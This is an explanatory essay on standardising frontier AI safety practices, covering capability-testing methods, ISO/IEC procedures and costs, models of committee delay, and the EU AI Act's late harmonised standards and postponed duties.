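# The costs of standardising AI safety practices, and when the benefits outweigh them

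## What it means to standardise a safety practice

Standardising a practice means making one way of doing something the way everyone in a field expects it to be done. Engineers did this for screw threads in the nineteenth century and for electrical equipment in the twentieth. AI companies, governments and standards bodies are now working out how far to do it for AI safety, meaning the tests, safeguards and procedures that companies use to try to keep their models from causing serious harm. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A standard can spread a good practice to companies that would otherwise skip it. But writing and following a standard takes time and money, and if the experts who write it choose badly, a whole industry makes the same mistake.

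### From a company's habit to a legal yardstick

One safety practice is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from a non-profit supported by the AI industry, describes three common ways to do this. The quickest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence in a laboratory. The most demanding method is simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the steps of an attack, with and without the model, and the developer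 measures how much the model raises their success rate.

When only one company follows a safety practice, its staff decide what the practice is. They choose the tests and the score that counts as worrying, and they can change both at any time. Many companies have written their practice down in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All the policies METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, so the practice had spread before any standards body took it up.

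Shared guidance is the next stage. The UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) before an international summit, for which it had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, partly so that they could learn from one another. The Frontier Model Forum's report also pools methods. Such guidance gives companies a common vocabulary and saves a newcomer from inventing its own tests. But it leaves them almost entirely free, and it is hard to see how a company could violate it. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, calls its overview "a snapshot of current practices" and accepts that any method that rigorously connects evidence to safety conclusions may be just as valid.

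A formal standard would narrow that freedom. A recognised body would publish an agreed text, outsiders could compare a company's conduct with it, and any change to the text would have to go through the body's procedure. Dangerous-capability testing does not appear to have reached this stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, set out how it hopes to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

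The last stage comes when a law relies on the standard. Legislators usually write in general terms and need someone else to supply the detail. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary aid to complying with the EU AI Act, lacks some of that detail. It says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to a model, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code leaves open what that means in practice. A developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about how much access is appropriate. A standard could settle the question, and a company that departed from it would then risk legal trouble as well as criticism. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission would try out the code first and delay standards for these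 models, possibly leaving companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. A law can therefore require a practice before a standard for it exists, but each company may then carry it out differently.

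### What counts as a standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a standard in their Guide 2 as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics for activities or their results", for "common and repeated use", and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* adopts this narrow definition, while some scholars use a broader one that includes documents from business consortia and other informal groups. The narrow definition is more useful for counting costs because much of the cost comes from the formal procedure. Under the ISO/IEC rules, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", so a committee cannot simply outvote a serious objector.

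The definition requires agreement, approval and order but does not mention safety, so a document could meet every part of it while describing a test that misses the danger. Official approval alone does not make a standard either. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Companies with access to such a framework may test their models well under it, but outsiders cannot adopt it, criticise it or check whether anyone meets it.

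Standards also differ in what they fix:

- A prescriptive standard fixes the method or design. The British Standard Whitworth for screw threads, which dates from 1841, sets the angle of the thread at 55 degrees. A manufacturer with a better angle in mind cannot use it and still comply.
- A performance standard fixes the result and leaves the method open. The American four-fifths rule for spotting discrimination works this way: if an employer hires 50 of every 100 applicants from the most favoured group, a rate below 40 in 100 for a protected group is a warning sign. A standard could adopt that figure and leave employers to find their own way of meeting it.
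- A process standard fixes how an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI, covering the organisation's procedures and not the score that any particular model must reach.

A standard for capability testing could take any of these forms. A prescriptive standard might list the exact questions and the number of attempts per question. A performance standard might require a test sensitive enough to detect a specified rise in a novice's success rate. A process standard might require the company to keep its testers separate from the team that builds the model and to name the person who decides on release. The choice affects how much damage a mistake in the standard can do. If the listed questions turn out to be useless, a company following the prescriptive standard must keep asking them, whereas one following the process standard can replace them. However,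 a company could follow every procedure in a process standard and still run a poor test.

A technical specification sets out exactly what to do or measure, in more detail than a standard, and is easier to revise. Many products don't need one. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of shipping containers, which can be built and tested using only a standard with dimensions and performance requirements. They argue that AI does need specifications, at least for now, because testing methods change too fast for a standards committee to write them down in useful detail. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models, are an example. Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them and developers need a harder one. A standard could therefore require a company to use a benchmark that still distinguishes strong models from weak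 ones, and a specification could name the benchmark.

The same division would help with the access problem in the EU code. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can put questions to the model but cannot look inside it, and they receive minimal information about it. The middle level gives them partial access and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and receive comprehensive information. A general rule about "appropriate" access could then refer to a defined level. The terms "standard" and "specification" are not always used consistently, however. ISO uses the title "Technical Specification" for some documents on which experts have yet to reach full consensus, and EU officials describe standards themselves as translating law into technical specifications.

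### Why safety standards need outside pressure

When people think of standards, they often think of compatibility. If two railway companies use different track gauges, trains cannot run from one line to the other, and both companies lose traffic. Each gains by adopting a common gauge, even one it would not have chosen, so they need little outside pressure to do so.

A safety standard poses a different problem. Suppose a developer spends two months testing whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The developer pays for the tests and releases its model later than a rival that skipped them, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards addressing externalities typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives. Their interviews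 support this conclusion. A few AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, had begun to gain users, but the experts described these as exceptions.

Customers can push companies to adopt a standard when a few of them dominate a market. A large retailer, for example, can require certificates from its suppliers, who will change their practices to keep the contract. Frontier AI developers face less of this pressure, because companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models and no single customer has a retailer's leverage. Reputation may be a stronger incentive. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models in July 2026, he expected companies to welcome the "frontier" designation as a mark of prestige, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Under his plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up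 to 30 days before release, but once the testing protocol had proved itself, passing it would become a condition of entering the American market.

Safety standards can benefit the companies that follow them, which may explain why the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed that plan within a day. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the tests, and companies also gain when one set of requirements replaces several conflicting national ones. Safety standards therefore differ from rail gauges in degree. Companies can have good reasons to want a common safety standard, but each still has a reason to do less than it requires, whereas a railway that departs from the common gauge mostly hurts itself.

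### Who writes standards, and who checks them

Formal international work on AI standards takes place mainly in a joint committee of ISO and IEC, in which 45 countries participate and another 25 observe. Countries vote through their national standards bodies, one vote each. In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint AI committee in June 2021.

Several other organisations write documents that resemble standards without going through such a procedure. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues guidance and tests models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its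 recent guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum lists support for standards development among its mandates, and the consortium MLCommons writes safety benchmarks.

Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, have the staff to develop and run tests, and companies seem comfortable working with them. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described OpenAI as largely absent from the traditional standards bodies. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September 2026, but through the network of safety institutes. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law (*Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

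Writing a standard and checking who follows it are separate jobs. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not certify companies, so a company that wants a certificate has to go to an outside certifier. A certificate covers only what its standard requires. A customer can learn from a management system certificate that the company has certain procedures, but not whether its latest model is safe.

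Some standards also have legal effect in the EU. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law. If the Commission approves the finished text, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so a company need not show that its approach satisfies the law, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. Companies may still comply in another way, but they lose that protection. The standard is voluntary, but the protection pushes companies to follow it much as a legal duty would, even where the standard contains errors.

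Whether to standardise a practice depends on three quantities. The first is the cost of making and following the standard, from the hours experts spend in committee to the tests and audits companies pay for. The second is the harm from standardising the wrong practice, including harm that a better practice would have prevented while the standard kept the worse one in use. These must be weighed against the third, the safety gained when more companies do something that works and outsiders can check that they do it. The second and third tend to grow together, because a standard that every developer follows spreads a bad test as effectively as a good one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, while those who act late could leave society exposed to serious risks.

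## Why writing a standard takes years and costs so much

A committee that writes a standard has to get experts in many countries to agree, and most of them have other jobs. The rules allow the argument to go on for years, and the experts' employers usually pay for the hours.

### From proposal to publication

On 5 October 2026 a single set of procedures came into force for all ISO and IEC committees, including the joint committee that works on AI. The times below come from those procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026).

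| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The countries on the committee vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the vote |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes a text | No fixed time |
| Committee draft | Countries comment and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies vote | 12 weeks, or 8 for a revised draft |
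| Final vote | National bodies vote on the finished text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

A proposal passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting countries approve it and enough of them (normally four or five, depending on the committee's size) promise to send experts. At the enquiry and the final vote, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication.

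Voting periods have fixed lengths. For a project that needs only one committee draft and one enquiry, the votes and the comment period add up to 38 weeks, just under nine months. The rest of the time goes to drafting, argument and office work. The experts work on their draft until they agree, and the comment rounds continue until the committee's chair decides there is consensus. The committee must respond to every comment, and if a meeting fails to settle the text, it must circulate another draft within 12 weeks.

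ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned, so not everyone has to agree. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but they can go ahead if they fail. A single company that keeps objecting can therefore slow a committee down, but it probably can't stop it.

Until October 2026, an ISO committee starting a project chose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. Under ISO's older rules, the enquiry draft had to be ready 12 months before the end of the track. A committee that missed a deadline had six months to decide whether to continue, publish a less formal document, drop the project or ask for up to nine more months. A project that skipped the optional steps could take as little as nine months, according to *Komitéarbeid* (2025), a course from Norway's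 national standards body, Standard Norge.

ISO has now abolished the tracks. Every project must reach the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard (Rossi, 2026, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*). If it doesn't, the central office cancels it. This is stricter for committees that used to let projects overrun, but a project that would once have had an 18-month deadline can now take twice as long before the office cancels it.

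The time limit starts only when the committee accepts the proposal, which may come after a preliminary study of up to 24 months. It also pauses while several laboratories try out a test to see whether they get the same results. With a full preliminary study and the extension, a standard could take more than six years within the rules. If a country proposed a standard for dangerous-capability tests in October 2026, the first vote would end around January 2027. The committee would then have until January 2030 to reach the final vote, or January 2031 with an extension.

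Experts have most of the 36 months, or about 156 weeks, to write and argue over the text. One comment period and one enquiry vote take 20 weeks, and the committee's secretariat may use up to 36 more to compile comments and prepare texts, which leaves the experts about 100. Standard Norge tells new members to expect two or three international working group meetings a year, so the experts might meet only four to six times in those 100 weeks. Much of the delay may be the wait between meetings.

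### What one standard cost

ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility that ISO published in November 2010, has one of the few published cost estimates for a single standard. It covers the period from early 2003 to September 2009. For the national committees, which met to agree their countries' positions, the calculation runs as follows:

- 80 committees × 12 people × 7 meetings × 8 days = 53,760 working days. The 8 days include preparation as well as the meeting itself.
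- 53,760 days × $325 a day = about $17.5 million.
- 80 committees × 12 people × 7 meetings × $450 for travel = about $3.0 million.

The national committees cost about $20.5 million, and their time amounts to about 240 years of full-time work for one person. The international working group cost another $51.3 million, which brings the total to about $72 million.

The estimate comes from a website run by Guido Guertler, a former head of standardisation at Siemens, and appears to be his own. *Is ISO26000 ready for revision* (Guertler, 2024) lists his roles in the project, which included observer for the International Chamber of Commerce and expert for NORMAPME, a European association of small firms. He therefore knew the process from the inside, but he was not a neutral source on its cost.

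The figures are rough and could be too low or too high. A rate of $325 a day is low for an expert, and doubling it would raise the national committees' cost to about $38 million. The total also leaves out ISO's own infrastructure, some of the outside organisations that took part, and the last year or so of work. But it assumes that all 80 countries sent 12 people to all seven meetings, which seems unlikely.

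Guertler's figures imply 56 days per person over nearly seven years, or about 67 hours a year. This looks plausible, since Standard Norge tells members of a national committee that follows international work to expect more than 40 hours a year, and those who take part internationally to expect more than 100, plus travel.

There doesn't seem to be an independent total for ISO 26000. Dupendant (2016), in *Case study of Regulatory Co-operation*, an OECD study of ISO, explains that such totals are rare because most contributions are people's time, which nobody invoices. She reports that national bodies provided committee secretariats with the equivalent of about 500 full-time staff in 2015, while ISO's central office had about 137. Estimates of company spending are easier to find. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, cite an estimate of $50,000 a year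 for a medium to large company to take part in one standards organisation, and a magazine's suggestion that IBM spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. They warn that such estimates vary widely.

ISO 26000 is also an extreme case. Its subject affected governments, companies, unions and campaigners everywhere, and few technical standards involve 80 national committees. If only five countries had taken part, under the same assumptions the work would have taken 3,360 working days and cost the national committees about $1.3 million. A standard for frontier AI would probably fall between these two cases, though its experts would cost far more than $325 a day.

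### Why committee members hold out

Standards used to take even longer. Developing one at the IEC took an average of 87 months in 1991, according to an annual report that Farrell and Simcoe cite. They model part of the delay as a war of attrition, in which committee members have rival proposals and each waits for the others to give up.

The model has two players, such as companies, each with its own proposal. Each knows how good its own proposal is, but for the other's it knows only how likely each level of quality is. They can't combine their proposals or pay each other to concede, so the contest ends when one of them gives up. Both would prefer either proposal to no standard, but neither gets anything until then.

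Once they agree, both companies benefit in proportion to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner gets a larger share, for example because it owns a patent on the technology or has a product ready to ship. Farrell and Simcoe call this advantage vested interest and measure it as v = (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's share and L is the loser's. When the winner gets twice as much as the loser, v is 1.

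Waiting can select the better proposal. The company that holds out and wins gets the larger share of the value of its own proposal, while the company that concedes gets a smaller share of the value of its rival's. Having a better proposal therefore increases what a company gets by winning but doesn't change what it gets by conceding. So the company with the better proposal waits until the other concedes, even though nobody on the committee has judged the technology.

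Agreeing on a standard takes longer when companies have more to gain from having their own proposal chosen. The company with the weaker proposal concedes at once if the winner gets no more than the loser, but when the winner gets much more, even a company with a poor proposal will wait in case its rival's is worse. The delay is longest when both proposals are good, although that is often when the choice between them matters least.

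An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Farrell and Simcoe's formula then implies that the share of the standard's value left after the delay is (1 − q²)^v, where q is the weaker proposal's quality and v is 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser. With v at 1, the companies keep 75% of the value if q is 0.5, but only 19% if q is 0.9.

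Tossing a coin at the start would avoid the delay but would often pick the worse proposal. A third option is to let the companies hold out for a while and then toss the coin. The table compares the average quality of the chosen proposal under each method, after subtracting the loss from delay.

| Winner's share | Hold out to the end | Coin toss at once | Coin toss at the best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
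| Same as the loser's | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 (no toss needed) |
| Twice the loser's | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times the loser's | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Holding out works better than an immediate coin toss when the winner's advantage is modest, but worse when it is large. A delayed toss works better than either whenever there is vested interest, because companies with weak proposals concede early. If neither company has conceded by the time of the toss, both proposals are probably good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the middle row, the best time for the toss is when companies with proposals in the bottom third would have conceded. In the last row, it is sooner, when only companies with proposals in the bottom fifth would have conceded.

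Few committees would toss a coin, but Farrell and Simcoe point out that a neutral party could choose instead, without knowing which proposal is better. This could be a government agency that sets a deadline and then chooses, a committee member who has the deciding vote and no stake in the outcome, or a customer large enough to settle the matter by adopting one proposal. The companies would often agree to such a rule before they knew how good their proposals were, but afterwards a company with a strong proposal would want to keep waiting. Another remedy is to reduce the winner's advantage, for example with rules on how patent owners license their technology.

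In the model, patience is a sign of quality, but in practice a large company can also wait because it has more money. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge this, and note that small firms often want a standard sooner, so holding out may favour the large firms' proposals. They measure success by the participants' gains, which could differ from the public's.

A more serious problem for safety standards is the model's assumption that everyone prefers some standard to none. That is reasonable for a plug or an internet protocol, but an AI developer might prefer no standard for dangerous-capability tests, because it could then run fewer of them. If so, it loses nothing by waiting, so its holding out doesn't suggest that its proposal is good. A deadline would be more valuable here than the model implies, provided that missing it led to a decision. Under the new ISO rules, missing it leads to cancellation,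 which is what such a developer would want.

### How commercial interests slowed internet standards

The best evidence on this kind of delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied whether IETF committees became slower as more of their members had money at stake. He examined the committees and their proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a mainly academic project into a large business.

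Simcoe measured the stakes by the share of a committee's participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Private-sector members are more likely to have a product or patent that depends on the result. But committees can also slow down for other reasons, such as a backlog of editing. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes to describe new ideas without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. If standards slowed down more than these documents did, conflict was a likely cause.

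Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, so the typical standard took about eight months longer. The effect was larger for standards in the layers of the internet closest to users, where the technology was changing faster. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

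The share of private-sector members is only a rough measure of conflict. The comparison group controls for delays that affected both kinds of document, but not for changes that made only standards harder to write, such as having to work with more existing products. The IETF also had few competitors, so companies couldn't easily take a proposal to a friendlier organisation. Frontier AI developers can, since they have the Frontier Model Forum and the government safety institutes. Like the model, the study concerns compatibility standards. Still, it suggests that a committee becomes noticeably slower when its members have more to gain from the result, as is likely on any committee that sets tests for commercial AI models.

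### Who can afford to take part

The costs fall mostly on the participants. Experts and national delegates have to cover their own travel and time, as Dupendant reports, and their employers usually fund both. A large AI company can easily spare someone for a hundred hours a year, or about two and a half working weeks, but for a start-up of ten people that is a real loss. An academic or campaigner may have no employer willing to pay. Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said newcomers also need time to learn the process before they can have much influence.

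The time and cost of writing a standard affect who takes part. Standard Norge notes that 99% of European companies are small or medium-sized, but that they are often under-represented in international standards work because they lack resources. Farrell and Simcoe explain that everyone can use a good standard whether or not they helped to write it, so people with only a general interest tend to leave the work to others. Those with a particular solution to promote have a reason to pay to take part, and committees end up with too many of them. For a standard on AI testing, they would probably be the companies whose models it covers.

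Civil society groups can join an ISO or IEC committee as liaison organisations, and the committee must treat their comments the same way it treats a country's, but they have no vote. To work with a whole committee, they generally need members across a large region and a formal way of reaching a common position. A small AI safety research group would probably not qualify, so its staff would have to go through their national standards body.

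Poorer countries have a vote but often lack the money and experts to use it well. In *International Standards at the heart of development* (2025), ISO welcomed a World Bank report that called for greater participation from all countries. ISO also runs a "twinning" scheme, in which a more experienced national body helps one in a developing country. Some governments also fund participation, as in Norway, where a ministry pays for consumer representatives to travel. Voting by correspondence costs less than travelling to meetings, and technical committees now make most of their decisions that way. But a country that votes on a finished draft has less influence than one whose expert helped to write it.

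Unequal participation can make a standard worse as well as less fair. A requirement that is easy for a company with a large testing team may be impossible for a small company, and the committee may not realise this if no small company takes part. People whom a model might harm could object that a test ignores the risk to them, but only if they can afford to attend. Delay makes participation more unequal, because each extra year of meetings costs money and the participants with the least are likely to leave first.

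### Objections also find mistakes

A slower procedure for writing standards can be better, because objections sometimes reveal errors, and an error is much cheaper to correct before publication than after every company has built its procedures around it. A few months of argument are worthwhile if they show that a proposed test for biological risk can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Several ISO and IEC rules help. A country that votes against a draft at the enquiry or the final vote has to give technical reasons, or its vote doesn't count. The deadline excludes time spent comparing results between laboratories, so a committee can check that a test works without using up its allotted time. ISO and IEC also forbid technical changes to a text that has passed the final vote, and a country that discovers a mistake during that vote can only try to defeat the draft or wait for the next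 review. The committee therefore has a strong reason to hear objections early.

Simcoe agrees that some delay is useful. In his own model, unlike Farrell and Simcoe's, proposals improve while the committee talks, so waiting can produce a better standard. The committee waits too long only if its members gain from having their own proposal win and can't cheaply compensate the losers. He attributes the eight months he found to commercial conflict, which suggests that most of that time was not spent catching errors. But he did not test whether the standards that took longer were better.

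Useful objections are hard to tell apart from obstruction. The rule requiring technical reasons stops only the most obvious obstruction, because a company with a patent to protect can usually find a technical argument for its own design. An objection is more likely to be useful if people with nothing to gain also make it. That is another reason to pay for independent researchers and smaller countries to attend, even though more participants make a standard more expensive to write.

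## When a law has to wait for its standards: the EU AI Act

Legislators wrote the EU AI Act assuming that a committee would finish a set of standards before the main duties began. The committee was late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties.

### Broad duties, with the detail left to a committee

Many of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as AI applications that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which are supported by the voluntary code of practice instead of standards.

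A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make sure people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure or a way to measure it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, could measure accuracy against the choices of human recruiters or against how well the new employees later did their jobs. Software that copied the recruiters' prejudices would score well by the first measure. Someone has to choose the measure and decide how often the software may be wrong.

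The EU left these choices to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. This is how it usually regulates products. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission can refuse to list a finished standard, but it cannot write the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

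This arrangement lets legislators pass a law without first settling how to measure accuracy, but the law's timetable then depends on a committee they do not control. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate.

### A deadline the committee was unlikely to meet

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The Act did not enter into force until August 2024, so JTC 21 spent the first 15 months after the request writing standards for a law that was unfinished or not yet in force. The Commission replaced its request in 2025 to match the final text.

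In 2025, Adam Leon Smith reported in his newsletter that the standards, due by August that year, would slip into 2026. Under the original deadline, JTC 21 had 27 months to write a whole set of standards, while the new ISO rules allow 36 months for a single one.

In February 2025, six months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They still found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

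The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different people should be able to repeat its tests and get the same result. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is unusually difficult to standardise. If a system can give different answers to the same question, a standard has to specify how many times to ask it. If its accuracy depends on the data, passing a test with applicants in one country may be little evidence of how it will perform in another.

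JTC 21 couldn't simply adopt an international standard either. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, and rejected it because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people. A company could manage its own legal and commercial risks well under the ISO approach and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly.

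Smith also blamed the size of the task, the limited resources of the standards bodies, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. He wrote that the EU had asked for standards in some areas where no established practice existed. In those areas, a committee has to invent a practice and agree on it at the same time.

### The October 2025 shortcut

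In October 2025, after the deadline had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote.

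ISO and IEC also sometimes skip the final vote, so the October package departs more from normal practice in how it handles comments. Normally, a committee that receives a good technical objection at the enquiry corrects the draft and puts the new text to a vote. Under the package, JTC 21 would publish the draft and address the comments in the next version, which it would start work on immediately.

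This could leave an error in the published standard even after someone has pointed it out. Suppose an expert shows during the enquiry that a proposed accuracy test misses a common kind of discrimination. If enough countries still approved the draft, companies would use the faulty test until the next version appeared. CEN members must adopt a European standard unchanged as a national standard, so the error would spread to 34 countries.

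The small drafting group carries a different risk, because some of the people left out may have had good reasons for holding up the draft. The group would probably write faster because it had fewer people to satisfy, but working group members who had argued over a text for two years could now comment only once others had finished it. CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns in advance, saying that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and that the measures were temporary.

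The package makes more sense if the alternative is no standard at all. A company with an imperfect standard at least knows what authorities will accept, and a new version can correct the mistakes. But the benefit depends on the new version arriving quickly, and the committee that has to write it was already late with the first.

### The first standard and the ones still missing

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to appear. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal.

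| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's first request | May 2023 | 0 |
| Draft ready for enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
| Approval vote closes | June 2026 | 37 |
| Publication | July 2026 | 38 |
| Listing takes effect | October 2026 | 41 |

Getting to the enquiry took about three-quarters of the time before publication, so voting periods and office procedures account for only a small part of the delay. JTC 21's first standard took only slightly longer than ISO now allows, so the committee was not especially slow.

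EN 18286 is a process standard. The enquiry draft has chapters on management responsibility, staff competence, system design and testing, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not cover the Act's requirements on accuracy, data or human oversight.

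EN 18286 is also less useful while the other standards are missing. According to the draft's introduction, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for companies that provide AI systems. A company can therefore use EN 18286 to organise its compliance work, but it needs other standards to learn what compliance requires of a particular system. For fundamental rights, the draft referred readers to a risk management standard, prEN 18228, which was then only a working draft.

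The process standard probably came first because it was easier to write. Its writers could borrow from established management standards such as ISO 9001, and the draft includes tables matching its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. They could also require a company to test its system without deciding which test was best, whereas the writers of the accuracy standard have to decide.

The other requested standards cover subjects including risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 at the end of July 2026, it said the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. None of the other standards could give companies a presumption of conformity in October, because the Commission had listed only EN 18286.

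In November, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* that the EU had adopted a China-led international standard on data quality. The claim came from a press conference held by the Chinese market regulator. Even if it is correct, the Commission would still have to list the standard. Its title also suggests that the standard sets out a process for managing data quality, not a level that the data must reach.

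### How the delay moved the law

The Act's high-risk duties were set to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Smith reported that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in 2025 that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act applied. On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented a package to reduce businesses' administrative burden (European Trade Union Confederation, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). One proposal would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support.

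That link could have rewarded delay, because a company that wanted to avoid the duties could have postponed them by prolonging the arguments in JTC 21. The adopted law instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, a delay of 12 months (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have started.

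A fixed date gives companies on the committee a reason to finish the standard on time, because if it is late they must meet their duties without the presumption of conformity. But legislators have now moved the date once, and companies may expect them to move it again.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement both to late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their supervisory and assessment arrangements. It argues that these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some postponement might have been necessary even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

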